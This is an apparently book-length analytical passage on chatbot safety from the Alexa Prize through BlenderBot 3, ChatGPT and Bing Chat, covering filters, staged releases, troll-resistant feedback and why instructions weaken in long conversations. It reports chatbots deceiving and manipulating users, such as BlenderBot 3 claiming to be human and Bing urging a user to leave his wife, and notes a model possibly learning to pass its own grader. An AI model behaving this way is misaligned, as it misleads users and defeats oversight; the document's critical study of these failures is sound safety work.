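Kobza and colleagues concluded from the false alarms that they should combine their classifiers with rules. The resulting filter passed a reply if all the classifiers labelled it safe with an average score above 80 per cent. The paper calls this score "accuracy", but it appears to be the classifiers' confidence. When the score was below 80 per cent, the filter relied on a list of unsafe words and phrases.

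The team compared the two methods on the four public collections. The table gives the F1 scores out of 100, with the largest gain first:

| Collection | Gain from the word list | Classifiers alone | Classifiers and word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiaSafety | 8.8 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| CyberBully | 7.4 | 82.7 | 90.1 |
| StereoSet | 6.7 | 67.8 | 74.5 |
| TweetOffensive | 3.0 | 89.3 | 92.3 |

The average gain was 6.5 points. The filter still did worst on StereoSet, which tests for stereotypes. That is unsurprising, since a stereotype can be expressed without offensive words.

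The design is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms. If the classifiers have low confidence about the line on martial arts, the list lets it through because the line contains no banned word. But the list would also pass "Yes, you are very bad person" if the classifiers had low confidence about that. The test data came from the same collections as the training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how the filter would perform with Alexa customers.

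The word list could also stop the bot from discussing sexual subjects at all. According to *Alquist 5.0*, the contest's strict safety rules left the team little room to weigh this restriction against the bot's ability to converse.

### Stanford's dialogue graph

A filter has to check a new sentence in a fraction of a second. The Stanford team had a language model write many of the replies weeks in advance, so that fewer had to be checked this quickly. *Dialogue Distillery* (Chi, Kim and colleagues) describes the result as a dialogue graph, a network of questions, expected answers and replies.

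For a bot question such as which city the user likes to visit, the team asked GPT-3 for about 200 answers that different people might give, including a lonely 70-year-old and a ten-year-old who likes television. Software grouped similar answers, and GPT-3 wrote a reply for each group, which typically added about 50 branches. ChatGPT then wrote a follow-up question for each branch, and the process could repeat. The team used only invented answers at this stage and sent no customer's words to OpenAI.

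The graph grows quickly. With 50 groups of answers to every question, a second round requires 2,500 replies and a third 125,000. The team therefore normally stopped after two prepared questions, let a live model continue, and switched off branches that users rarely reached. Its finished bot had 2,859 nodes, of which 2,757 dealt with a particular person, place, food or other subject.

The graph helps with safety because people can read and correct it before any user hears it. The team stored it in a simple language of its own, which members who had never programmed could write. If a prepared reply was offensive, they could delete only that reply. GauchoChat's builders could change a prompt or tighten a filter, but couldn't be sure Vicuna would never produce something similar again.

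Someone still has to read the replies to inspect them. Crowd workers checked the graph's facts, but Chi and colleagues don't say whether anyone read every reply. Inspection also doesn't guarantee honesty. In the sample script about Harry Potter, the bot answers "That's actually my favorite as well!" whichever book the user names.

Conversations that reached the more general machine-written nodes had an average rating of 3.59, compared with 3.24 for those that did not. As with the Madrid team's module, conversation length may explain part of the difference. GPT-3.5 also ranked conversations that used the graph above handwritten ones, but it gave the same ranking every time for only about half of the pairs.

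The team wrote scripts for users who talked about personal troubles instead of using a live model, because it expected generated replies to become toxic quickly.

### Control, speed and coverage

Response speed affects safety as well as ratings because filtering takes time. GauchoChat gained time by speaking a short opening while Vicuna generated the rest of the response, but a filter can't block the opening once Alexa has spoken it.

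While Alexa was talking and the user was thinking, a small model in Stanford's bot guessed what the user would say next, and Falcon, a model with 40 billion parameters, prepared replies to the most likely guesses. If a guess was right, the bot could answer at once. Otherwise, a smaller and faster model than Falcon replied. In a test on users who said little, the guesses were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for always guessing "yes" or "yeah".

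| | GauchoChat | Alquist 5.0 | Chirpy Cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could check in advance | The instructions to the model | The scripts, the instructions and the word list | The graph, including its replies |
| Published speed | Search limited to 4 seconds, reply to 10 | 2.2 seconds on average for its language-model component with Vicuna | Under 0.1 seconds for the software that runs the graph |
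| What happened on an unexpected subject | Vicuna replied as usual | A language model took over for a few turns | A general node or a live model replied |

Chirpy Cardinal's builders had the most control over content they had prepared, but this covered only part of the conversation. When the bot brought up food, subject-specific nodes handled 78 per cent of the remarks that named something recognisable, compared with 17 per cent across the whole bot. General nodes could answer some of the other remarks, but the bot also regularly used text that a model generated live, so the team still needed protection against unsafe output. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this risk remained.

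They also describe a drawback of control. A bot that relied heavily on prepared dialogue rushed from question to question without seeming to listen, while one that relied heavily on live generation seemed to listen better but let the conversation drift.

### Amazon's classifier and certification tests

Amazon gave every team an updated classifier with one output for offensive content and another for personal information. The check for offensive content, like Prague's filter, combined a trained model (RoBERTa) with a keyword system, while the check for personal information used keywords alone. Teams could run either check on the user's words or the bot's reply.

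The personal-data check addressed a risk evident since the 2018 breach, when an intruder compromised a key to one bot's transcripts. Keywords are better at catching obvious disclosures, such as "my phone number is", than a story that reveals where somebody works. Johnston and colleagues report no precision or recall for either check, but they do report 89.85 per cent precision and 78.67 per cent recall for a tool that detected when a bot contradicted itself.

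Each bot also had to pass certification before it reached customers. Amazon tested whether the bot filtered its replies and responded suitably when a user raised sensitive, controversial or inappropriate topics. As in 2017, employees then tried the bots, and the teams got reports on them.

Certification tests predict a language model's behavior less reliably than a script's, because a model can answer the same question differently the next time. The teams also kept changing their bots. They worked towards certification until the end of January 2023, but Vicuna was not publicly released until two months later, so the January tests can't have covered the model that wrote the winning bot's replies. Amazon's overview mentions many certification requests during the contest, so some bots may have been retested, but it doesn't specify whether a new model required this.

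The fifth contest was also the first to use devices with screens, so teams had to avoid showing unsuitable pictures. GauchoChat prompted Vicuna to write child-friendly search terms and used an image library with a safe-search option. The Stanford and Santa Cruz teams generated pictures for popular topics in advance and checked them by hand.

### The results

GauchoChat won the main prize of $250,000. NAM, from the Stevens Institute, came second and Alquist third. The top two bots used little or no handwritten dialogue. Stanford won the new science prize, also worth $250,000, according to *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023).

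No team met the goal of a 4.0 rating and 20 minutes with the judges. According to the same article, at least two-thirds of the conversation also had to match a human's pace and coherence. Among ordinary users, the best seven-day average rating was 3.50 when the finals began, and only one conversation in ten lasted longer than 9 minutes 8 seconds. On devices with screens, those figures were 3.54 and 14 minutes 27 seconds.

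The comparable figures for all devices in 2021 had been 3.56 and 12 minutes 7 seconds. Johnston and colleagues report that the best daily ratings eventually overtook those of 2021, but ratings were generally lower. They think ChatGPT had raised users' expectations. That is plausible, but the new bots were also slower, and they still made things up, contradicted themselves and changed the subject before users were ready. Johnston and colleagues report no comparison with an earlier winner, like those Amazon made in 2020 and 2021, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from users' expectations and how much from the bots.

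## BlenderBot 3 and other research chatbots opened to volunteers online

Amazon supplied the Alexa Prize teams with users, but researchers outside the contest had to find their own, mostly through messaging apps and social media. Many of these volunteers did not take the task seriously.

### ConvAI and DSTC9

The Conversational Intelligence Challenge, or ConvAI, ran in 2017 and 2018 as part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the first contest, volunteers discussed a short passage from Wikipedia with a partner who might be a bot or a person. According to *The RLLChatbot* (2018), a paper on one of the entries, volunteers could vote each reply up or down and then scored the conversation from 1 to 5 for quality, breadth and engagement. More than 1,500 volunteers took part. The best of the ten bots scored 2.746 for quality, while people scored 3.8.

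The organisers of the Conversational Intelligence Challenge found that some volunteers did not enjoy discussing encyclopedia articles, so in 2018 they switched to small talk. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, explain that each bot had to play a character with a short profile, such as an artist with four children and a new cat. Volunteers could talk to the bots on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Separately, paid workers on Mechanical Turk rated how much they enjoyed a conversation and guessed which of two profiles the bot was using.

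Many of the volunteers' conversations were senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions. The organisers had no systematic way to separate these from the good ones, so they ignored all the volunteers' results and awarded the main prize based on the paid workers' scores.

That was a fair way to choose the best conversationalist. But none of the scores in either year measured whether a bot had said anything harmful. The organisers also ignored how the bots had coped with rude people when they set aside the volunteers' results. They published the conversations, though, so other researchers could still study the question.

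The ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9) had a track in which the public talked to bots through DialPort, a website run by Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022), the organisers recruited English-speaking adults with Facebook advertisements. They wanted unpaid users because paid ones may do only the minimum needed to get their money. *The DialPort tools* (2022) reports that the site connected each visitor to a random bot without naming it, and that some visitors left after one or two turns.

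The organisers collected 4,651 conversations with 11 bots on an advertising budget of $2,500, or about 54 cents per conversation. Mechanical Turk workers then scored the conversations that had at least four turns, rating qualities such as coherence, depth, consistency and likeability.

The 4,651 conversations exclude those the organisers had already removed because they found offensive terms, such as curses or racist phrases. This spared the workers from reading them, but it also meant that a bot that used a racist phrase had that conversation dropped from its record instead of losing points.

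### How Meta prepared BlenderBot 3

Several organisers of the 2018 ConvAI contest worked for Facebook's research laboratory, including Kurt Shuster, Jason Weston and Joelle Pineau. Four years later, Shuster and Weston helped build BlenderBot 3, and Pineau had to defend it in public. Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, opened the chatbot to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022.

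BlenderBot 3 used a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each message, the model first decided whether to search the internet or consult its notes on the conversation, then wrote a reply using whatever it found (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*).

BlenderBot 3's content filter used a classifier and a keyword list to check both the user's message and the bot's reply. If either check found a problem, the bot changed the subject with an unrelated remark, a method many Alexa Prize teams also used. BlenderBot 3 also had separate checks for medical subjects and for users who intended to harm themselves, each with prepared messages. Meta's published safety tests measured offensive replies and bias, not how well those messages worked.

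The previous version, BlenderBot 2, had used a different method called "baked-in" safety, which Jing Xu and other Meta researchers introduced in 2020. The researchers replace the bot's unsafe replies with safe ones and train the model on the edited conversations, so that it learns to change the subject without a separate filter. Shuster and colleagues chose a filter for BlenderBot 3 because their evaluations suggested it was safer and kept the conversation engaging.

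Meta warned users more clearly than Amazon had. A banner stayed on the screen, warning that the bot had faults. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022), before users could start, they had to tick a box accepting that the bot was for research and entertainment and was likely to say untrue or offensive things. They also promised to report such statements and not to provoke them deliberately.

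The terms also allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research after removing identifying details. A second box, ticked by default, shared the current conversation unless the user unticked it. Each reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside it. A user who chose thumbs down could give a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate", and the bot then apologised.

### The first weekend

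Journalists began publishing false and offensive replies from BlenderBot 3 within days. The bot told a *Wall Street Journal* reporter that Donald Trump was still president and "always will be". Bloomberg also reported that the bot said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) traced some of these replies to screenshots that the *Journal*'s Jeff Horwitz had posted on Twitter.

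Thorbecke reported for CNN, in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, that BlenderBot 3 called itself "alive" and "human" and claimed to have a wife. Other replies mainly embarrassed Meta. For example, the bot told the BBC that Mark Zuckerberg's company "exploits people for money" (Geo News, 2022).

Popular Science's *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation* describes a longer exchange in which the bot said that Jews "certainly are" too influential and linked this to finance. When the reporter objected that this was an old conspiracy theory, it brought up studies of Jewish intelligence. It apologised only after a second objection, when it also said that it did not want to discuss the topic and asked about travel plans. The redirection worked, but it should have come two replies earlier.

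Unlike Tay, the bot probably did not pick up its prejudices from the public that weekend, although the article's title suggests that it did. Shuster and colleagues state that Meta trained the model in large batches and did not update it while people were talking to it. The antisemitic claims could have come from its original training data, a web page it had found or the user's own words. Gary Marcus, a researcher and critic of such systems, suggested to CNN that the bot said Trump was president because most of its data dated from his term. The bot could have looked up the answer, but only if it first classified the question as needing a search.

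Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, replied on 8 August in a note added to the company's announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She wrote that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but that public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11 per cent of the bot's replies as inappropriate, 1 per cent as off-topic and 1.36 per cent as nonsensical. The announcement based these percentages on 260,000 bot messages, so users would have flagged fewer than 300 as inappropriate.

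### How many inappropriate replies users missed

User flags record objections to replies but don't measure how many bad replies went unreported. Ten months later, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) provided a better estimate, based on a sample of messages from the first three and a half months. Three paid workers judged each sampled message, and the majority decided.

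Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if the filter had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, and as standard otherwise. They admit that this cut-off is fairly arbitrary.

| | Standard | Adversarial | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 | 227,637 |
| Bot messages that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Bot messages that paid workers judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
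| User messages that paid workers judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% | 10.3% |

The paid workers found about 11 times as many inappropriate replies as users had flagged. If their rate held for all 2.76 million bot messages, about 30,000 were inappropriate. Pineau's figure was accurate as a count of complaints, but it made the bot look much safer than it was.

The flags were also imprecise. The workers rated as "good" 46 per cent of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, so the flags had a precision of at most 54 per cent. Their recall was at most about 5 per cent. Users who are trying to elicit offensive replies have little reason to flag them, and users in adversarial conversations flagged replies no more often than other users, although the workers found four times as many inappropriate replies in those conversations.

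On these figures, more than a third of the inappropriate replies came in standard conversations, about one for every 14 conversations, so hostile users do not account for the whole problem.

Publicity probably affected the results too. Xu and colleagues report that the small number of users Meta attracted with advertisements before the launch were much less hostile. After the press coverage, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and Zuckerberg. A quieter release might therefore have produced lower rates.

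### Learning from users when some are trolls

Meta wanted to use people's feedback to improve the bot, but some users would label good replies as bad, or the reverse. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to learn from honest users ("helpers") while ignoring malicious or careless ones ("trolls"). They took messages that paid workers had labelled safe or unsafe, assigned them to imaginary users and changed the labels to imitate different kinds of troll.

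Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several groups. For each group, train a classifier on the other groups and have it predict the labels.
2. Compare the predictions with the labels that users gave.
3. If a user disagrees with the classifier too often, discard everything from that user.
4. From the remaining users, discard only the individual messages on which the user and the classifier disagree.
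5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

A troll's pattern of false labels is easier to detect than a single false label hidden among many messages. The classifier can learn from partly false data because honest labels tend to agree with one another.

A gentler method gives each message a trust score that also depends on the user's other messages:

score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

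Trust in a label is the probability that the classifier gives it, and α sets how much the individual message counts. Suppose that α is 0.5 and two people label the same message safe, while the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.6. The first person's other labels have an average trust of 0.9, so this label scores 0.75. The second person's other labels average 0.2, so the score is 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, the method keeps the first person's label and discards the second's.

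The table gives the final classifier's error rate when all users were helpers and when half were trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. The trolls in the last column sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and always labelled them safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half trolls who call unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4% | 31% | 21% |
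| Discard suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of which labels are false | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Discarding both suspicious users and suspicious messages cut the error rate from 31 to 12 per cent against ordinary trolls, not far from the best possible result of 8 per cent. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate by only one percentage point. Discarding users alone worked less well, partly because even a troll who lies 80 per cent of the time provides some correct labels.

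The last column is more worrying. Ju and colleagues write that none of their methods improved on ordinary training there, but the four in the table did worse. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages, so the classifier had little evidence that they were unsafe. Ju and colleagues consider this kind of troll realistic.

They also tested the trust score on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. A version that considered each user's other messages was better at finding poor-quality messages than one that judged each message alone. This suggests that users who send one poor-quality message tend to send others. It is weaker evidence that the method can resist deliberately false feedback, because the sample was small and the users had not labelled their own messages.

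### BlenderBot 3x

Meta had promised to share the data it collected, and in June 2023 it released more than 353,000 conversations containing about 6.2 million messages. Xu and colleagues describe the release as ten times larger than earlier ones of its kind. The research team also used part of the data to train an improved bot, BlenderBot 3x.

The team first trained a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad. When trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, its predictions matched the paid workers' judgements 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing unreliable users with one of Ju and colleagues' methods raised this to 82.0 per cent. Training instead on about 23,000 of the paid workers' judgements, a quarter as many, gave a much larger improvement, to 88.8 per cent. Combining the two sources gave 89.2 per cent.

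The reward model then labelled the bot's old replies as good or bad, and the team trained BlenderBot on both. They used ordinary training for the good replies, which makes their words more likely. For the bad replies they used a technique called the Cringe loss, which makes each word less likely relative to another word the model might have used at that point. The team repeated the process on the new model's own replies, for three rounds in all.

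Paid workers judged 94.4 per cent of BlenderBot 3x's replies good and 0.4 per cent inappropriate, compared with 85.3 and 1.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. The bots were continuing conversations that had been harmless until then, so the comparison doesn't show how BlenderBot 3x treated hostile users.

Xu and colleagues ran experiments on a much smaller version, with 3 billion parameters. They also returned to baked-in safety, trying several forms of it. The table shows how often replies were safe in the most hostile conversations and how often the reward model rated replies good in general.

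| Training | Safe in the most hostile conversations | Rated good in general |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| With good and bad replies from the live trial | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| The same, plus one fixed safe reply | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| The same, plus safe replies that mentioned the topic | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| The same, plus examples of when not to use them | 99.6% | 90.4% |

Training the small model on people's preferences improved its conversation but not its safety. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model measured many things besides safety, and that some of the replies it scored highly were unsafe. Adding one fixed reply ("This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?") nominally solved the safety problem, but the model then used it in harmless conversations too. It needed examples of when to change the subject and when not to.

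The near-perfect scores deserve some caution. The same classifier selected the unsafe training examples and scored the results, so the model may have learned to pass that classifier in particular. The classifier also counted a change of subject as safe, which would be the wrong response to a user in distress.

The team also retrained the filter, and its F1 score on the live trial's data rose from 51.4 to 98.4. The starting score was low partly because the old filter had already blocked the replies it recognised as unsafe, so the unsafe ones left in the data were its mistakes. Xu and colleagues say that performance on older public datasets was unaffected, but their results show a fall from 86.2 to 78.7 on the dataset that workers had written to be difficult. Fixing the mistakes users had found seems to have made the filter worse at catching some others.

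### Why people in a good conversation don't report problems

Members of the same group also studied how the website itself affected people. For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) paid 40 Americans $100 each for a 90-minute session. Participants chatted with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

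Their comments help explain why users flagged so few replies. People had to interrupt the chat to judge a reply and press a button. One said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and added that any evaluation would have to wait until afterwards. If that is typical, people will give the least feedback when they are enjoying themselves, and a charming bot could collect fewer complaints than a dull one that behaves equally badly. Behrooz and colleagues suggest asking for feedback between topics, or when the user seems less absorbed.

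Participants also liked that the website's messages were clearly separate from the bot's, for instance when explaining that a safety check had stopped a topic. An Alexa Prize bot had only one voice, so users could not easily tell a blocked reply from a failure to understand.

Some of the other recommendations may conflict with safety. The half of participants who saw a simple cartoon face beside the conversation rated the bot's emotional awareness 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 among those who didn't. Behrooz and colleagues recommend such subtle human touches for sociable chatbots. They also advise against the word "bot", which made people think of customer service. But BlenderBot had told CNN that it was alive and human. A friendly face and a name like "Buddy", which one participant proposed, would make that claim easier to believe.

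The participants gave the bot close to the lowest possible score for offensiveness. These 40 paid participants each spent at most 20 minutes with it and saw little of what the journalists had seen, which supports Meta's claim that laboratory studies miss things.

### Whether the public had agreed to it

Behrooz and colleagues set aside the question of whether a company should release such a chatbot. Pineau answered that researchers can't build safe conversational systems without seeing how they fail in public, and that open research lets everyone learn from the failures. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, thought this "fair enough", since few people would want a company to launch a finished product that behaved so badly.

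Meta can make a good case for how it treated its users. They were supposed to be adults, they had read a blunt warning, and they could leave at any time. A tick box won't keep minors out, but Meta did warn users about offensive replies, which the Alexa Prize had not done. Meta also kept its promise to publish the data, so researchers without millions of customers could study real conversations, including hostile ones that the organisers of DSTC9 would have discarded.

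The objection is stronger on behalf of people who never used the bot. A user who accepts the risk of reading an antisemitic remark can't accept it for the Jewish people the remark is about. People who came across the screenshots on Twitter hadn't consented either. One could reply that the internet contains far worse, and that the screenshots probably taught many readers to distrust chatbots. Still, Meta decided that the research justified the harm, part of which fell on other people.

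The defence also depends on whether Meta needed a release on this scale to find the faults, and for some of them it probably didn't. In Meta's own tests before launch, at least one of three automatic tools flagged 27.8 per cent of the model's replies to deliberately provocative and unsafe messages when the filter was off. After Tay, Meta could also have expected reporters to ask about Jews and elections soon after launch, and paid testers could have asked the same questions.

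Meta could also have measured the problem during its small trial before the launch. Users in that trial flagged 0.16 per cent of the large model's 9,197 messages as rude or inappropriate, or about 15. If the true rate was the 0.59 per cent that paid workers later found in standard conversations, about 54 of the messages were rude or inappropriate. Shuster and colleagues had paid workers check disliked replies, but only from the 3-billion-parameter version, and the workers found none of them rude. Having workers read all 9,197 messages from the large model would have cost little, and Meta could have used the results to retrain the filter before inviting the whole country.

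## Research previews for the general public: AI Test Kitchen, ChatGPT and Bing Chat

In August 2022, any adult in the United States could talk to BlenderBot 3 about any subject. Google opened a much narrower test that month, and by February 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had released chatbots that they also presented as previews. The three companies differed in how they used staged access, which means starting with few users or few permitted uses and widening the release as faults are found.

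### Who could use them, and what the companies wanted to learn

ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* notes that Google had previously let only its own employees talk to LaMDA, its conversational language model. One of them, the engineer Blake Lemoine, came to believe that the model was a person. According to *Bing Unbound*, Google fired him after he hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's personhood.

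AI Test Kitchen, the app that opened LaMDA to the public, left little room for such conversations. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported on 25 August that Google would first admit small groups of Americans who had requested access. The app reached New Zealand in October, when Google (2022) described its three demonstrations. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to imagine it. In another, LaMDA divided a goal into smaller tasks. The third allowed open-ended conversation about dogs, and Google wanted to see whether LaMDA would stay on topic when the user tried to change the subject.

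Google's filters blocked words and phrases that broke its rules on sexual, hateful, violent or illegal content and on personal information. Its testers had found that LaMDA sometimes stereotyped people by gender or cultural background. LaMDA also sometimes failed to answer because it could not distinguish harmless uses of a term from hostile ones. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, so Google learned more than it would have from a thumbs-down.

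OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with far fewer restrictions. Anyone with an account could use it for free on any subject, and *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reports that a million people signed up within about a week. OpenAI had trained the model on people's rankings of its replies, partly so that it would refuse inappropriate requests. A separate classifier warned about or blocked some unsafe content, though OpenAI (2022) expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

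OpenAI asked users to report harmful replies and the filter's mistakes. It particularly wanted reports of harm that occurred when nobody was trying to provoke the model, and of risks it had not thought of. A small contest offered up to $500 in credits for such feedback, so OpenAI, unlike Amazon, gave the public a reason to look for faults. One early report came from a user who was clearly trying to provoke the model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, the user asked for a non-fiction-style story about the health benefits of crushed glass and flagged ChatGPT's answer as harmful.

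On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced its new Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. To use it, people had to join a waiting list and sign in with a Microsoft account, and children's accounts were not eligible. Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023) reports that the company admitted more than a million people in 169 countries within two weeks. The waiting list therefore delayed Bing by only about a week compared with ChatGPT.

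Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that classifiers checked searches, users' messages and the bot's replies. When they flagged something, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to an ordinary search. Hidden instructions, which Microsoft called the metaprompt, guided the bot's behaviour. Specialists had been trying to provoke harmful replies from GPT-4 since late summer 2022. Microsoft wanted the preview to show how people would use and misuse Bing before a wider release.

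### Bing Chat's first ten days

A GeekWire reporter found that Bing could do impressive research but repeatedly made basic mistakes, denied them and at times sounded almost furious. *Bing Unbound* describes how the chatbot declared its love for the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who wrote that the conversation disturbed him so much he couldn't sleep. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft cracks down on Bing Chat sharing its feelings* reports that Bing also revealed the name Sydney and urged one user to leave his wife.

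On the evening of 15 February, hours before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that Bing could become repetitive, or reply in an unintended tone, in sessions of 15 or more questions. It thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that most people would not see this because it took a lot of prompting.

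Microsoft also admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". This is surprising because the company had released another chatbot, Tay, seven years earlier.

Prakash (2023) reported on 17 February that Microsoft was considering a limit on how long people could talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing. Microsoft introduced one the same day, capping conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply (*The new Bing & Edge*). After the fifth turn, Bing asked the user to start a new topic and cleared its record of the conversation.

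| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The February session limits come from Microsoft's posts, and the later figures from Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Pureinfotech gives the first daily limit as 50 sessions, which would have allowed 250 turns, but Microsoft's post gives it as 50 turns.

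Microsoft justified the cap partly by saying that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. More conversations than that were long enough to go wrong, because problems could start at about 30 messages if Microsoft counted both sides' messages. The company did not publish the share of conversations that long.

Microsoft also changed the bot itself. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, as saying that Microsoft had to revise the prompt before it could raise the limit. Bing became abrupt when asked about its feelings. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether she could call it Sydney, it refused to discuss the name and ended the conversation.

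### Twenty minutes or five turns

The Alexa Prize had set a goal of 20-minute conversations, or 80 turns if a spoken exchange takes 15 seconds. At that pace, Bing's first cap would have ended a conversation after 75 seconds, and even the June limit would have ended it after seven and a half minutes.

Amazon treated conversation length as a sign of quality, and the reward used to train GauchoChat also favored longer conversations. People tend to leave bad conversations early, but longer conversations also give a language model more opportunities to go wrong. A 20-minute target gave teams no reason to look for these failures.

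Most Alexa Prize teams were unlikely to discover the problem by accident, because scripted lines don't change as a conversation gets longer, and most conversations were still short when language models took over in 2023. The Prague team's limit on consecutive generated replies was a small-scale version of Microsoft's cap, but it was less disruptive because a script could then continue the conversation.

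### How a long conversation weakens instructions

A chatbot's instructions usually stand at the start of the text that the model reads. To choose each new token (a word or part of a word), the model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to one. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share going to a prompt of P tokens after t more tokens would be

share = P / (P + t).

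A 300-token prompt would get half the attention after 300 tokens of conversation, and only 3 per cent after 9,700. The instructions are still there, but the attention is spread over much more text.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a small version of Meta's LLaMA 2 spread its attention unevenly. The share given to the prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply but fell sharply between turns.

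They also measured the effect on behaviour by having two copies of a larger LLaMA 2 talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be joyful. At every round, software substituted a test question and scored how well the answer followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own instruction and began following the other's. This resembles Microsoft's explanation that Bing copied the user's tone. These models are old, but the mechanism still exists.

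In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured how much the models' internal states differed afterwards. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the length of the shared text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. Making the text ten times longer reduced the difference to about 20 to 28 per cent of its earlier size.

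Xiang expects a prompt to influence later replies mainly through the text it has already produced. If so, a bot's polite replies help keep it polite, but one hostile reply becomes part of the text the model continues. Clearing the conversation, as Bing did after five turns, removes that reply and puts the instructions close to the next reply again.

This can't be the whole explanation, because companies also train a default character into the model, and that character doesn't depend on a prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that indicates how close they are to that character. They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions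 of AI's own nature.

The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. The length of a conversation may therefore matter less than its subject, and 40 turns about a spreadsheet could be safer than four about whether the bot is lonely. Lu and colleagues did not study Bing, but they found that messages pressing a model to reflect on itself were among those that caused the most drift, and Bing's users had asked about Sydney and its feelings.

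Their results also suggest a more precise remedy than a turn limit. Keeping the models' internal activity near its usual range cut harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering their scores on the ability tests.

### Long conversations since 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. So many users show signs of suicidal intent each week that even a rare failure of this kind could affect many people.

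OpenAI has since reported large improvements. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, from The Decoder, cites the company's figure of more than 95 per cent reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe replies in long conversations improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases, and by 16 per cent where the user might harm others. A model that was already safe 95 per cent of the time could not improve by 50 per cent, so the two reports must have used different tests or models. Without the starting rates, the improvements don't show how often ChatGPT still fails.

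The 2026 update also keeps short notes on earlier signs of serious risk so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later conversation. Under Bing's cap, by contrast, if a user had mentioned suicide in the second turn, the bot would no longer have had access to that message after the fifth.

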